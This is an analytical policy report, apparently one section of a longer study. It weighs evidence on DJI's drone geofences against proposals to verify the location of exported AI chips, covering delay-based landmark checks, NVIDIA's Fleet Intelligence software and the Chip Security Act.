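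The researchers returned to Daytona Beach for 30 days in August and September 2019. This time they compared the flights with approvals from LAANC, the FAA's online system for authorising flights near airports. Only 19 of 271 flights matched an approval, and 34.3% of the drones exceeded legal altitudes, according to General Aviation News' *New study shows most drones flying in controlled airspace lack FAA approval* (2020). Some of the other flights may have had permission by another route, but many were evidently unauthorised. DJI's hard blocks were in force at the time, but they covered a much smaller area than the airspace where pilots need FAA approval.

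### Near collisions at Dallas-Fort Worth

A much larger study, *Three Case Studies on Small Uncrewed Aerial Systems Near Midair Collisions* (Wallace, Winter and colleagues, 2023), combined AeroScope logs from Dallas-Fort Worth International Airport with the position signals that crewed aircraft broadcast to identify when drones came close to aircraft. The logs covered 459,549 flights by 28,995 DJI drones between August 2018 and July 2021. In 24 cases a drone came within 500 feet of an aircraft, about once in every 19,000 drone flights. Eleven cases involved airliners, seven involved helicopters and six involved small private aircraft.

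Ten of the airliner cases happened close to the airport's approach and departure paths, all in places where DJI's flight restrictions applied. Wallace and colleagues infer that the operators had either obtained an unlock from DJI or used a bypass, but they could not tell which. A third explanation is that some drones still had the map from before the 2018 redesign, since owners had to update their software to get the new one.

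One Mavic 2 accounted for eight of the ten cases. Its pilot flew it along a runway's approach path in 2020, and it came near eight airliners in 84 minutes. So at most three drones produced all ten cases in three years. Three drones were responsible for 13 of all 24 cases.

The known failures of the hard block at this airport were few, and very few pilots accounted for most of them. They don't give a failure rate, because AeroScope does not record how many other pilots tried to fly there and could not. The yearly counts of near collisions are also hard to compare. The researchers found three in 2018 and 2019 together and 14 in 2020, but most aircraft there did not have to broadcast their position until January 2020, so earlier cases were easier to miss.

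The helicopter cases had a different cause. All seven happened within 1.25 nautical miles of a heliport, but DJI's map generally gave heliports only a warning zone with a radius of 500 metres. If the pilots were standing near their drones, only two of the seven would have seen a warning. Stronger enforcement would not have helped in the other five cases, because the zones were too small to cover them.

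### The FAA-funded study of 2025

By the time DJI withdrew the blocks, researchers could also detect drones through Remote ID. ASSURE's *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025), an FAA-funded study that Wallace also led, used Remote ID receivers at sites in Indiana and at Daytona Beach to log 5,171 flights between November 2023 and November 2024. The receivers can detect any make of drone that broadcasts Remote ID, but in April 2025 only about half of commercial registrations and 31% of recreational ones included the equipment. The sample therefore leans towards people who follow rules.

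The researchers again matched flights near airports against LAANC approvals.

| Airport | Flights checked | Share matching an approval |
|---|---|---|
| Daytona Beach | 335 | 53% |
| Terre Haute | 376 | 32% |
| Columbus, Indiana | 409 | 19% |

The share at Daytona Beach had been 7% in 2019. DJI kept its hard blocks throughout those years, so something else must explain the difference. The mix of flights may be part of the explanation, because the 2024 data included survey work at an Amazon construction site and training flights by local colleges, whose pilots are more likely to ask for approval. The type of receiver had also changed. Since measured compliance at one airport rose sevenfold while the geofence stayed the same, a simple comparison of the years before and after January 2025 could mislead.

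ASSURE also examined one temporary restriction, in which the FAA closed the airspace within five nautical miles of a site in Indianapolis for a VIP visit on 24 July 2024. The receivers picked up two DJI drones in the closed area. The researchers suspected that one belonged to the police because it had a clear view of the protected site. The other had a poor view, which made a security role less likely. In Terre Haute, they also traced a suspicious flight from a fast-food restaurant over a federal prison and a county jail.

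These cases show that drones flew over protected places while DJI's hard blocks were still in force, but there are too few cases to show how often. ASSURE predicts that incursions will increase now that the blocks are gone, both in temporarily closed airspace and around airports, prisons and other infrastructure. The prediction is plausible, but it is based on DJI's large market share and earlier flights over restricted places. The study stopped collecting data before DJI withdrew the blocks, and its report says the effect of the withdrawal is unknown.

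### Temporary closures and outdated maps

When the Indianapolis closure began, a drone needed a map less than two hours old to have the correct hours. The FAA issued the final notice at 9:26 a.m. local time to correct the hours in an earlier one, and the first part of the closure began at 11:15. A map downloaded before the final notice would have shown the wrong hours or no closure at all.

A geofence could have stopped the drone that collided with a firefighting plane over Los Angeles in January 2025 only if the FAA had closed the right area, DJI had copied the closure into its map, the drone had downloaded the new map before take-off, and the pilot could not unlock the zone alone. Pilots could unlock the fire zones themselves, and accounts conflict on whether the FAA had closed the right area. The drone's map may also have been outdated, but that is not an established cause of the collision.

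When a map is out of date, the drone takes off as usual and the app gives no warning. A pilot who is used to the drone refusing to fly in forbidden places may take this as permission. Outdated maps therefore cause the most trouble for pilots who rely on the geofence instead of checking for closures themselves.

The U.S. Forest Service counted 218 drone sightings over active wildfires in 2025, 184 of them at the Eaton and Palisades fires in Los Angeles. Fire managers must ground their aircraft after each sighting, so a mistaken report can disrupt firefighting as much as a real drone. The published total doesn't separate sightings before 13 January from those after, so it can't show whether DJI's change affected the number of sightings.

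### FAA sightings before and after the withdrawal

Unlike these sensor studies, the FAA's count of drone sightings covers the period after January 2025. Pilots, members of the public and the police report the sightings, according to the FAA's *Drone Sightings Near Airports*.

DJI removed its blocks about two weeks into the first quarter of 2025. The Debrief reported 411 drone sightings for that quarter, up from 327 in the same quarter of 2024. Walker (2025), an industry witness, repeated the number in testimony to the House of Representatives as 411 "illegal drone incursions". Later counts collected by Magill (2026) in *FAA Data Shows Drone Sightings Near Airports Nearly Doubled in Second Quarter* make DJI's change a less likely explanation for the increase.

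| Period | With hard blocks | After the withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | About 312 (2023), 327 (2024) | 411 (2025), 320 (2026) |
| April to June | – | 617 (2025), 601 (2026) |
| July to September | – | 532 (2025) |
| October to December | 382 (2019) | 304 (2025) |
| Whole year | About 2,600 (2021) | 1,864 (2025) |

The early 2023 figure is calculated from The Debrief's statement that sightings rose 4.8% over the following year. The 2025 total is the sum of the four quarterly figures and includes the first 12 days of January, when the blocks were still in place. The 2021 total comes from the Dallas-Fort Worth paper.

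If the withdrawal had caused the rise in early 2025, the effect should have lasted, and probably grown as more owners updated their drones. Instead, the count for early 2026 fell slightly below the 2024 level. Total sightings in 2025 were also about 28% lower than in 2021, when DJI's blocks were in force.

The spring figures are less informative about the withdrawal's effect, because Magill gives no spring count from before 2025. Sightings fell by about 3% from April–June 2025 to the same months of 2026, but both periods came after the withdrawal. The near-doubling in his headline compares winter with spring, and he notes that reports seem to rise in warmer weather.

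Other changes could hide an effect of the withdrawal or be mistaken for one. Growth in private drone ownership should increase sightings. Remote ID, which became mandatory in September 2023, may reduce them by making pilots easier to identify. Penalties may also reduce them, since the FAA fined several operators in 2025 and suspended or revoked licences (FAA, 2026). The number of owners who had installed DJI's update by early 2025 is also uncertain.

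The number of reports also depends on how closely people watch for drones. Newsday reports that the Suffolk County sheriff stepped up monitoring around a Long Island airport in January 2025, after a surge of suspected drones there in late 2024. If other places did the same, the national count could have risen in the month of DJI's change even if no more drones were flying. The Los Angeles fires also occurred that quarter. If at least half of the 184 reports from the two fires entered the FAA's count, they would account for the whole rise of 84.

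Pilot reports are a poor measure of drones. In June 2026 a JetBlue pilot reported hitting a drone at about 3,000 feet near New York, but an inspection found no damage to the plane. Other pilots that spring reported drones at 4,000 feet and above. An ordinary DJI drone with its height limit intact cannot climb that far above its take-off point, so those pilots saw a modified drone, another make or something else. Reports also miss drones, because pilots often failed to spot them in experiments that the Dallas-Fort Worth paper reviews.

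For these reasons, the counts could easily miss a small effect. Suppose that one sighting in ten involved a DJI drone in a place where the hard blocks had applied. If the withdrawal doubled those flights, a winter count of 320 would rise to 352, well within the swings of recent years. The FAA's figures are therefore good evidence against a large and lasting jump in sightings, but nearly useless for ruling out a doubling of the flights that the blocks were meant to stop.

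Two other data series have similar problems. Crop-spraying pilots mostly work far from large airports, so changes in their reports probably reflect the spread of drones more than DJI's geofence. The share of spraying operators who reported an unsafe encounter with a drone rose from 11% in 2023 to 16% in 2024 and 20% in 2025, according to AVweb's *Ag Aircraft Drone Encounters Increased In 2025 Season*. It was rising before the withdrawal and did not rise faster afterwards. At the 30 busiest airports, drones accounted for nearly two-thirds of reported near misses with airliners in 2024, according to an Associated Press analysis of safety reports cited in Goytia (2025), *Drones Cause Two-Thirds of 2024 Near-Misses at US Airports*. The hard blocks were still working that year, so a serious problem remained despite whatever they prevented.

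### Careless and deliberate users

Careless users enter forbidden airspace without knowing the rule or checking the map, while deliberate users know about the limit and try to get past it. Many pilots probably fall in between and will ignore a restriction if doing so takes one tap.

The sensors used in the field studies don't record a pilot's intent, and they detect careless users fairly well but deliberate ones badly. AeroScope and Remote ID receivers both depend on signals that the drone sends out. Careless owners leave those signals on, but determined ones may turn them off, as the Russian "1001" firmware does, or build a drone that never sends them. The true number of deliberate flights could therefore be higher than any of the studies suggests.

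With that bias in mind, the evidence fits the view that hard blocks mainly restrained careless users. Tampa had no flights in Restricted Zones but many in zones where pilots only had to dismiss a warning. At Dallas-Fort Worth, at most three of nearly 29,000 drones were involved in near collisions with airliners inside the restrictions. Those pilots were not necessarily hostile, and some may have had an unlock from DJI.

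Careless flying was clearly common. Stephen Rice, a co-author of the Dallas-Fort Worth study, told General Aviation News that many operators "are not even aware of the rules they must follow". Estate agents' photographers and recreational pilots were among those responsible for flights near the airport, according to incident reports that Newsday obtained from Suffolk County for 2025, almost all from after the withdrawal. A hard block might have stopped such people. But without a matching count from earlier years, the reports can't establish that removing the block led to more of these flights.

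Researchers could run a better test by putting the same type of receiver back at an airport they had already studied, keeping DJI's old zone boundaries, and counting flights inside the former Restricted Zones. Tampa's count there was zero, so even a few new flights would be noticeable. Most of the increase would come from ordinary owners, since anyone with a bypass could already fly there. ASSURE plans a follow-up project with broader data collection, which could make this comparison if it returns to sites with good records from before 2025. Measuring deliberate users would require radar or cameras, which can detect a drone that sends no signal.

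## Engineering studies of location checks on AI chips

A drone with a geofence works out its own position from satellite signals. In the leading proposals for AI chips, outside computers send the chip a message and use its reply time to calculate the farthest away it could be. Most of the evidence about such checks comes from calculation and design analysis, with only a few tests on real chips.

### Timing a chip's reply

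Each chip holds a secret key. A landmark server at a known location sends the chip a random number that it has never sent before. The chip signs the number with its key and returns the signature. The server checks the signature to confirm which chip replied, and records how long the exchange took.

The signal travels to the chip and back, so the chip's distance from the server is at most the signal's speed multiplied by half the round-trip time. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows for at most about 100 km of distance.

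If a server in Singapore gets a signed reply from a chip after 10 ms, the chip must be within 1,000 km (200 km per ms × 10 ms ÷ 2). A reply from Shanghai, about 3,800 km away, would take at least 38 ms. Even a reply from Hainan, the large island off China's south coast, would take about 20 ms. The 10 ms reply therefore rules out both places, but the chip could still be in Singapore, Malaysia or parts of Indonesia.

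A slow reply proves much less, because the chip may be far away or the message may have taken a long route. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, gives the example of a message from Moscow to New York. The two cities are about 7,500 km apart, but the message travelled 11,050 km through Stockholm, Munich and Helsinki. At fibre speed, the round trip on that route takes at least 110 ms, so the delay would show only that the sender was within 11,050 km of New York.

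The time the chip spends signing also increases the bound, by 200 km if signing takes 2 ms. The server could subtract a typical signing time to get a tighter bound, but a chip that signed faster than expected would then appear closer than it was.

Congestion is easier to deal with because it can only delay a reply, so the server can repeat the test many times and keep the fastest result. Repetition doesn't help if the cable route itself is roundabout, and the operator then needs a landmark closer to the chip.

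### Why delay is harder to fake than a satellite signal

Civilian GPS signals are unencrypted, and a receiver cannot reliably tell real signals from counterfeits. IAPS cites one attack that researchers developed for about $200 and another in which researchers steered an $80 million yacht off course without its instruments showing anything wrong. GPS also works poorly inside a data centre. Some receivers resist counterfeit signals, but they typically need extra antennas or other hardware that would probably not fit on an AI chip.

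Timing is harder for a smuggler to fake. He can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but he needs it to seem closer. To pass off a chip in Shanghai as one within 1,000 km of Singapore, he would have to cut at least 28 ms from a round trip that takes at least 38 ms in fibre. A proxy server in Singapore would not help, because it would still have to forward the challenge to Shanghai and wait for the signature.

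This protection depends on the details of the scheme. Abdou (2018) showed in *Internet Location Verification* that internet users could evade the leading delay-based methods for locating them by manipulating delays in both directions. Delays can appear to shrink if, for instance, a machine can predict the challenge and answer it early. A random challenge that only the chip can sign prevents that.

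A scheme can also go wrong if officials assume that signals travel at the typical speed of internet traffic, which detours and queues make slower than light in fibre. If they assume 100 km per millisecond, for example, a reply after 40 ms would appear to come from within 2,000 km of Singapore. But a chip in Shanghai, which is farther away, could reply that quickly over a direct private cable. IAPS warns about this use of dark fibre, privately used cable that avoids the public internet's congestion and routing.

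Officials can avoid the problem by assuming the highest signal speed an attacker could achieve. Radio and satellite links are faster than fibre, carrying signals at close to the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond. At that speed, the 10 ms reply puts the chip within 1,500 km of Singapore, which still rules out Shanghai and Hainan.

The stricter assumption creates trouble for honest owners because their traffic does travel through slow cables. After experiments with real network delays, IAPS thought that chips might fail to prove their location in more than half of cases. The problem is worst near borders, where the reply has to be very fast. The distances in the first three rows below are from IAPS, and the times follow from the formula.

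| Landmark, and place to rule out | Distance | Reply must take less than, at fibre speed | At vacuum speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gdańsk, Kaliningrad | 100 km | 1 ms | 0.7 ms |
| Singapore, Kuala Lumpur | 300 km | 3 ms | 2 ms |
| Seoul, Qingdao | 600 km | 6 ms | 4 ms |
| Singapore, Shanghai | 3,800 km | 38 ms | 25 ms |

A data centre in Seoul with a landmark in the same city might achieve 4 ms. One in Gdańsk would need a landmark very close by and almost no delay in the equipment between them.

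IAPS considers it easier to show that a chip is outside a restricted country than to find a chip that could be anywhere, and thinks chip designers should probably add the easier check as soon as possible. Finding a chip is harder partly because its owner can distort the location estimate by adding different delays to the replies that go to different landmarks.

Published accuracy figures vary widely. IAPS gives a range of about 10 to 1,000 km for methods based on delay. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports a more recent estimate of about 20 miles (32 km) at best, which corresponds to a round-trip time of a third of a millisecond. That is accurate enough to distinguish Singapore from Shanghai, but not two data centres in the same city. IAPS also notes that most existing methods assume a cloud company moving its customers'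 data abroad to save money, but a smuggler would try harder to deceive the server.

### CSET's comparison of methods

The 20-mile estimate comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. Its September 2026 report *Tracking AI Chips*, which Feldgoise wrote with Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, judges each method of finding a chip on its verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability.

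By these criteria, CSET prefers timing checks for routine monitoring and physical inspections for investigating leads. It rates timing checks as more robust than inventory software, video inspections, inspections by mail and other forms of geolocation.

The Malaysian case described earlier shows why location checks need to be repeated. An inspection before the chips left for China could have been accurate that day but useless a week later. After the move, regular timing checks would have received slower replies or none. IAPS suggests treating a change in a chip's usual delay as one warning sign, though this can also happen when a data centre changes its internet connection.

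In a companion cost-benefit analysis, CSET found timing checks more cost-effective than inspections. The advantage should grow with the number of chips, since a network of servers can test more chips at little extra cost, while inspectors must travel to every site. CSET still wants a small number of inspections, because a suspicious delay can't show who moved a chip or why.

CSET describes the cost of location verification as "feasible but non-trivial". IAPS was more optimistic in 2024, estimating that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years, or less than $10 per chip if spread over 100,000 chips. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that smugglers sent more than 8,000 chips worth $300 million to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company. At that price, about $37,500 per chip,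 the system IAPS describes would cost less than 27 chips.

The low figure is believable for servers and software, but investigating the leads would cost extra. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, as extremely short of resources. A cheap detection system could easily produce more leads than BIS can follow up.

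CSET recommends that regulators start by letting companies choose their own methods. After a testing period, BIS could require the best methods or continue to let companies choose. Testing would provide evidence missing from the engineering studies, though companies may prefer the method that is cheapest to run, even if others are harder to fool.

CSET also says a single organisation should be responsible for knowing where each chip is supposed to be and for reporting chips found elsewhere. This could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party. CSET wants a third party certified by BIS to run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. The concern is reasonable, because a chip designer that ran the servers would be collecting evidence that its own customers had broken the law.

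CSET expects timing checks to produce leads and raise the cost of smuggling, as Feldgoise described earlier. But it says the method's "significant shortcomings" limit its net value and have received too little attention. The report thus supports using timing checks as an investigative tool, and gives little reason to expect them to end smuggling.

### How capable an attacker the studies assume

IAPS sorts attackers into three types, borrowed from an earlier CNAS report. Minimally adversarial attackers, such as American technology companies, spend little on attacks and are very afraid of being discovered. Covertly adversarial attackers, such as international shell companies, will spend a lot but still want to avoid being discovered. Openly adversarial attackers, such as hostile states, will spend even more and don't mind being discovered.

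Even an insecure method like GPS may be enough against the first kind, because the risk of punishment deters cheating. IAPS says the software or hardware has to be exceptionally secure against shell companies and provably secure against states.

Most chip smugglers appear to work covertly, and they have money. On 1 October 2026, US authorities arrested a man accused of sending servers worth more than $300 million to China with shipping papers for Malaysia and Singapore, according to El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026). Such an operation could afford to hire specialists to attack a chip. IAPS's cheap software-only system would therefore need a high standard of security to stop smugglers, its main targets, and IAPS concedes that moderately advanced attackers could manipulate delay-based methods.

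IAPS still expects location checks to discourage most attackers. It argues that if officials also kept a central register of chips, faking locations on a large scale would become much harder, and probably impractical for most attackers other than states. AI Frontiers also reports the view that the checks could be useful without being fully secure. This is plausible for smuggling, because each additional expense reduces profits and each failed check may prompt an investigation.

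*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* sets a higher standard because it also covers agreements between countries. A government that relies on a rival's chips to prove the rival's compliance with a treaty has to worry about attacks by the rival's intelligence services. The paper lists resistance to physical tampering by well-resourced attackers, possibly including states, as an open problem. It also calls for designs that protect chip owners' private data and work in many kinds of computing cluster.

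The CNAS primer from 2024 takes a middle position. Its warning about well-resourced attackers with physical access, mentioned earlier, applies directly to smuggled chips.

These studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. A check that can be defeated for $10,000 per chip could still ruin much of a smuggler's business, but a government trying to train a strategically important model might gladly pay that price.

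### Silent chips, stolen keys, false alarms and resale

The simplest way for a smuggler to defeat a location check is not to answer it. The check does not stop the chip from working, so he can keep it from contacting the landmark servers and go on using it. Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, objects that owners could disable simple location pings, or route them through proxy networks, with relative ease. The objection about disabling pings is much stronger than the one about proxies, which is weak against a signed and timed reply for the reason given above.

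If officials know that a chip should be answering, they can at least treat silence as a sign that something may be wrong. But chips are also silent when they are switched off in transit or in a warehouse, and some data centres stay disconnected from the internet for security. A smuggler could claim any of these reasons. Officials may learn more by watching whole shipments, since 2,000 chips that stop replying in the same week are harder to explain than one broken chip.

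An attacker who extracts a chip's secret key can fake replies to location checks instead of ignoring them. A computer in Singapore could sign replies with the key while the chip runs in Shanghai, and the timing would match a chip in Singapore. Tee and Happel point out in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that people with physical access to a chip may be able to extract its key.

The damage from an attack depends on how many chips it compromises. If every chip has its own key and the attacker must take each one apart, the work increases with the number of chips. A firmware flaw could be far worse, because one person could find it and everyone could use it. DJI's users benefited from this kind of weakness, since a single modified file worked on every drone of the same type.

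Tee and Happel propose identifying a chip by small physical differences in its hardware rather than by a stored key. Their prototype recognised individual chips with up to 100% accuracy in small-scale tests. This is promising, but small tests can't show how often two chips among hundreds of thousands would look alike. The differences would also have to be hard to imitate, even for an owner with plenty of time to measure them.

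Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes another approach, in which systems that are normally kept together keep checking that the others are still nearby. To hide a move, a smuggler would have to move all of them together. This should work well against the theft of a few machines, but less well against the Malaysian scheme, because the smuggler could have kept all his chips together.

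False alarms affect far more people than attacks do. Suppose smugglers have moved 1,000 of 100,000 chips to China, and all of these fail the check along with 5% of the rest. Officials would have 5,950 failures to investigate, and about one in six would be smuggled chips. If half of the legitimate chips failed, as IAPS feared under the strictest speed assumption, only about one failure in fifty would be a smuggled chip.

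Officials can narrow these down with further tests, more landmarks and other records. While the check only reports, an error means that an honest owner loses some time answering questions. If regulators later combined it with a location lock, as IAPS notes they could, the same errors would shut down lawful data centres. A system accurate enough to produce leads may therefore be far from accurate enough to control a lock.

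Resale causes a different problem, because a timing check shows roughly where a chip is but not who owns it or where its licence allows it to be. If a company in Singapore legally sells its chips to one in Japan, their new location will trigger an alarm if the register still lists the old owner. If the chips stop responding, investigators will contact the Singapore company, which no longer has them.

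CNAS (2025) suggested that BIS require notice whenever a controlled chip changes owner or leaves the country to which it was first exported. CSET's proposal for a single responsible organisation addresses the same gap, since that organisation would track a chip through several sales. Both ideas depend on sellers reporting honestly. A smuggler's shell company will not, but prosecutors could then charge it with failing to report.

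A chip can also pass every location check and still serve a prohibited customer. Hoefer gives the example of a server in Singapore, which could be running ordinary services for an American company or training models for an intermediary with ties to China. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* treats a chip's location, its user and the purpose of its use as separate things to verify, and timing helps only with location.

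### NVIDIA's software and tests on real chips

NVIDIA has built software that could do part of this job. In December 2025, The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* reported that the software would estimate a chip's location from the delay in communicating with NVIDIA's servers. An NVIDIA official expected it to be about as accurate as other internet-based services. The feature would come first to Blackwell chips, the newest generation at the time, which had better security features for this purpose.

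NVIDIA presented the software as an optional tool that helps data centres monitor temperature, power use and performance. The product, Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026. In a technical post, NVIDIA explains that customers install a small program on each machine, and the program sends information to an online dashboard. The dashboard can group machines by the physical or cloud location the customer enrolled them under.

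Auditors who used only those enrolled locations would be relying on what customers had told them. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that NVIDIA has not specified how it will verify location during audits. The software can prove cryptographically that Blackwell and later Vera Rubin chips are genuine, but it cannot do this for older Hopper chips.

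That leaves out hardware that smugglers have already handled. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* describes an investigation by C4ADS, a nonprofit research group, that traced $13.4 million worth of processors through regional trade routes. The processors included the H100, a Hopper chip, and the older A100. Tom's Hardware also reports that NVIDIA does not automatically receive location data from every customer who uses the software.

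NVIDIA later required some customers to enrol, starting with Southeast Asian cloud companies that wanted official partner status. On 30 November 2026 it announced a wider expansion of its compliance programme. All neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power) outside the United States will have to use Fleet Intelligence, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*. NVIDIA gave no start date. It will also continue to check chips in person at customers' sites.

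NVIDIA says the software already covers more than 100,000 data-centre processors. This shows that customers can run it on a large scale, but not how well it detects smuggling, because the customers who enrolled voluntarily were probably among the least likely to smuggle. NVIDIA also runs the servers that receive the data, which is the conflict of interest that CSET wants to avoid.

Other tests on real chips have been smaller. Transformer reports a demonstration of the landmark method on H100 chips, so the basic exchange does not depend on Blackwell's newer features. IAPS used real network delays for a case study of Japan and China, which tests the distance estimates but not the security of the key. Along with Tee and Happel's fingerprints, these results show that the components can work when nobody is attacking them, but they provide little evidence of how long a smuggler with stolen chips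 and a good laboratory would need to defeat the components.

### NVIDIA's limit on cryptocurrency mining

NVIDIA has more experience with attacks on a limit built into its cheaper graphics processors. In early 2021 cryptocurrency miners were buying up cards meant for video games. That February NVIDIA released the GeForce RTX 3060 with a limit that detected the calculations used to mine Ethereum, a popular cryptocurrency, and cut their speed by about half. A company spokesman said that a secure handshake between the chip, its firmware and its driver (the software a computer uses to operate the card) would prevent anyone from removing the limit.

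NVIDIA itself released the first way around the limit. In March 2021, less than three weeks after the card went on sale, it published a test version of its driver containing internal development code that switched off the limit in some configurations. NVIDIA withdrew the driver, but people had already downloaded copies and could share them, just as drone owners had kept DJI's old firmware.

In May 2021 NVIDIA announced similar limits for several other cards. By August miners had software that recovered about 70% of the full mining speed. NiceHash, a marketplace for mining power, released software that restored full speed on most of the cards in May 2022, a little over 14 months after the first limited card went on sale. Ethereum stopped using mining that September, so the limit would soon have lost its purpose anyway.

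The limit did slow mining on many cards for much of that period. But miners had a strong financial motive to defeat it, millions of cards were in circulation, and anyone could download the finished bypass. Miners could also change their calculations until the card no longer recognised them as mining. A timing check is harder to evade this way, because the server only has to verify a signature and measure a delay. The mining case is a closer precedent for proposals to limit chips by the type of calculation they perform.

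The faulty driver is the part of the episode most relevant to location checks. The cards accepted it because it was genuine NVIDIA software. Digital signatures can keep other people's software off a chip, but they don't protect against a mistake in the vendor's own release, and such a mistake could disable the location check on every chip that installs the release.

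## Legal requirements and company incentives for chip safeguards

No US law required DJI to build geofences into its drones, so the company was free to drop them when they became a burden. Similarly, NVIDIA decides which customers must run its location software and can change its mind. The Chip Security Act would take part of that decision away from chip companies, but how much depends on the bill's wording, which has become looser since it was introduced.

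### From a separate bill to the defence package

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 with Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, leads the Senate version, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that endorsed the bill. On 26 March 2026, a House committee approved an amended text by 42 votes to 0, according to two bill trackers, The Lobby's *Chip Security Act* and FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*.

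Supporters then tried to attach the Act to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. By November the Senate's version included the Act, but the White House had not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee and the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed, gave his approval on 3 December. Eastland reported the next day that the Act had changed very little and that the final package had not yet appeared.

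The most detailed recent wording is in Huizenga's (2026) *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, a proposed addition to the House defence bill dated 28 June. The enacted version could differ.

### Which chips and which checks

The June text covers the advanced chips and computers listed under certain export-control categories, and close equivalents, but only if they are designed or marketed for data centres. It excludes ordinary central processors and network-switch chips, and every chip inside the United States. Gaming cards would also be excluded, even if a buyer used them in a data centre, unless the maker had marketed them for that use.

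The requirement applies when someone exports a covered chip, re-exports it to another country or transfers it within a foreign country. It would therefore cover chips already abroad only when someone next re-exports or transfers them, which a smuggler would not report.

The Department of Commerce could accept several kinds of check:

- periodic audits or inventories at the site where the buyer is supposed to keep the chips
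- periodic attestations from an American company, its subsidiary or another reliable entity that it can account for every chip
- location signals exchanged with a trusted landmark server
- other methods that can show with "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip

An American company giving an attestation would also have to certify that it keeps secure control of the chips' operation, repair and disposal. A large American cloud company could certify this for its own data centres abroad, but a reseller that ships chips on to customers could not honestly do so.

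Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the Act, described its aim as tagging every chip that leaves the country. The text doesn't require this, since Commerce could accept audits or attestations instead. Commerce could also set different requirements for different regions and companies. A sensible rule might accept attestations from established American cloud companies and require location signals from resellers in places with a history of diversion. But Commerce could also accept audits everywhere.

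*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a post by a blogger who disclaims any legal experience, points out that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice, so the people being inspected could move incriminating items first. The Malaysian smuggler described earlier fooled inspectors in a similar way.

### Looser deadlines and duties

If the defence bill becomes law at the end of December 2026, Commerce will have to give Congress a report on possible mechanisms by late July 2027 and proposed rules by late September. The final rule and the requirement itself will be due by the end of December 2027.

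Commerce would then have until the end of 2028 to assess stronger mechanisms and could take up to two more years to require them. The next president's administration, which takes office in January 2029, could therefore be the one to decide whether to require them.

Rehman found that the March 2026 committee text extended several of the original bill's deadlines. The June text kept the longer deadlines and weakened the duty to report suspected diversion.

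| Provision | May 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic security mechanisms | Within 180 days | Within one year | Within one year |
| Rule on reporting suspected diversion | Required within 180 days | Required within one year | Optional |
| First assessment of stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years | Within two years |
| Stronger mechanisms that Commerce finds appropriate | Required | Optional | Optional |

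Rehman assumes that pressure from the semiconductor industry lengthened the deadlines, but offers no direct evidence. Commerce could also act before the deadlines.

The change to the reporting duty could matter more than the delays. The March text required the final rule to make companies notify BIS whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not gone to a forbidden destination. Evidence of tampering would have triggered this duty, as would a chip that stopped responding, once its owner had had a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. Under the June text, Commerce "may" include such a duty. If it doesn't, a company could learn that 2,000 chips had stopped responding and have no obligation under this Act to report it.

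The June text also changed how much Commerce must require. The committee version called for mechanisms "to the maximum extent practicable". The June text ties the requirement to what Commerce recommends in its own report, and those recommendations must be feasible, cost-effective and compatible with American technological leadership. A department that made only cautious recommendations would therefore have to require little.

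The June text also doesn't settle who has to keep a safeguard working. It requires the product to have a mechanism, exempts companies that only manufacture other firms' designs, and leaves Commerce to clarify which people and companies the rule binds. They could include the chip's designer, the company that builds it into a server, the exporter or the data centre operator. The text imposes no explicit duty to patch firmware or run landmark servers for the life of the chip. This matters because the burden of running a safeguard can grow long after it is built, as it did with DJI's zones.

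One useful provision would require Commerce to estimate the cost of defeating each stronger mechanism on a large scale. Nobody published such an estimate for DJI's geofence, and the engineering studies of location checks don't provide a reliable one for chips.

### Kill switches and Chinese suspicion

The June text answers much of NVIDIA's objection to remote shutdown. It says nothing in the Act directs Commerce to require a mechanism that could hinder how a chip works, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The Act also doesn't direct Commerce to require anything that would meaningfully weaken a chip's cybersecurity.

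However, the clause limits only what the Act itself requires. It doesn't forbid Commerce from using other legal powers, and a separate clause preserves the department's existing enforcement authority. The later assessments must cover ways to prevent tampering and may cover ways to prevent unauthorised use. So although the Act requires only reporting, a customer who fears that reporting will turn into blocking has some basis for that fear in the text.

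The text also does not direct Commerce to mandate location checks that need physical changes to chips. This makes the requirement cheaper and quicker to introduce, but the checks then depend on the security hardware that chips already have. If a smuggler can extract the secret key from a current chip, Commerce could not use this Act to require a redesign.

Chinese officials have treated tracking and remote shutdown as related threats. In July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features. NVIDIA denies that its chips contain backdoors.

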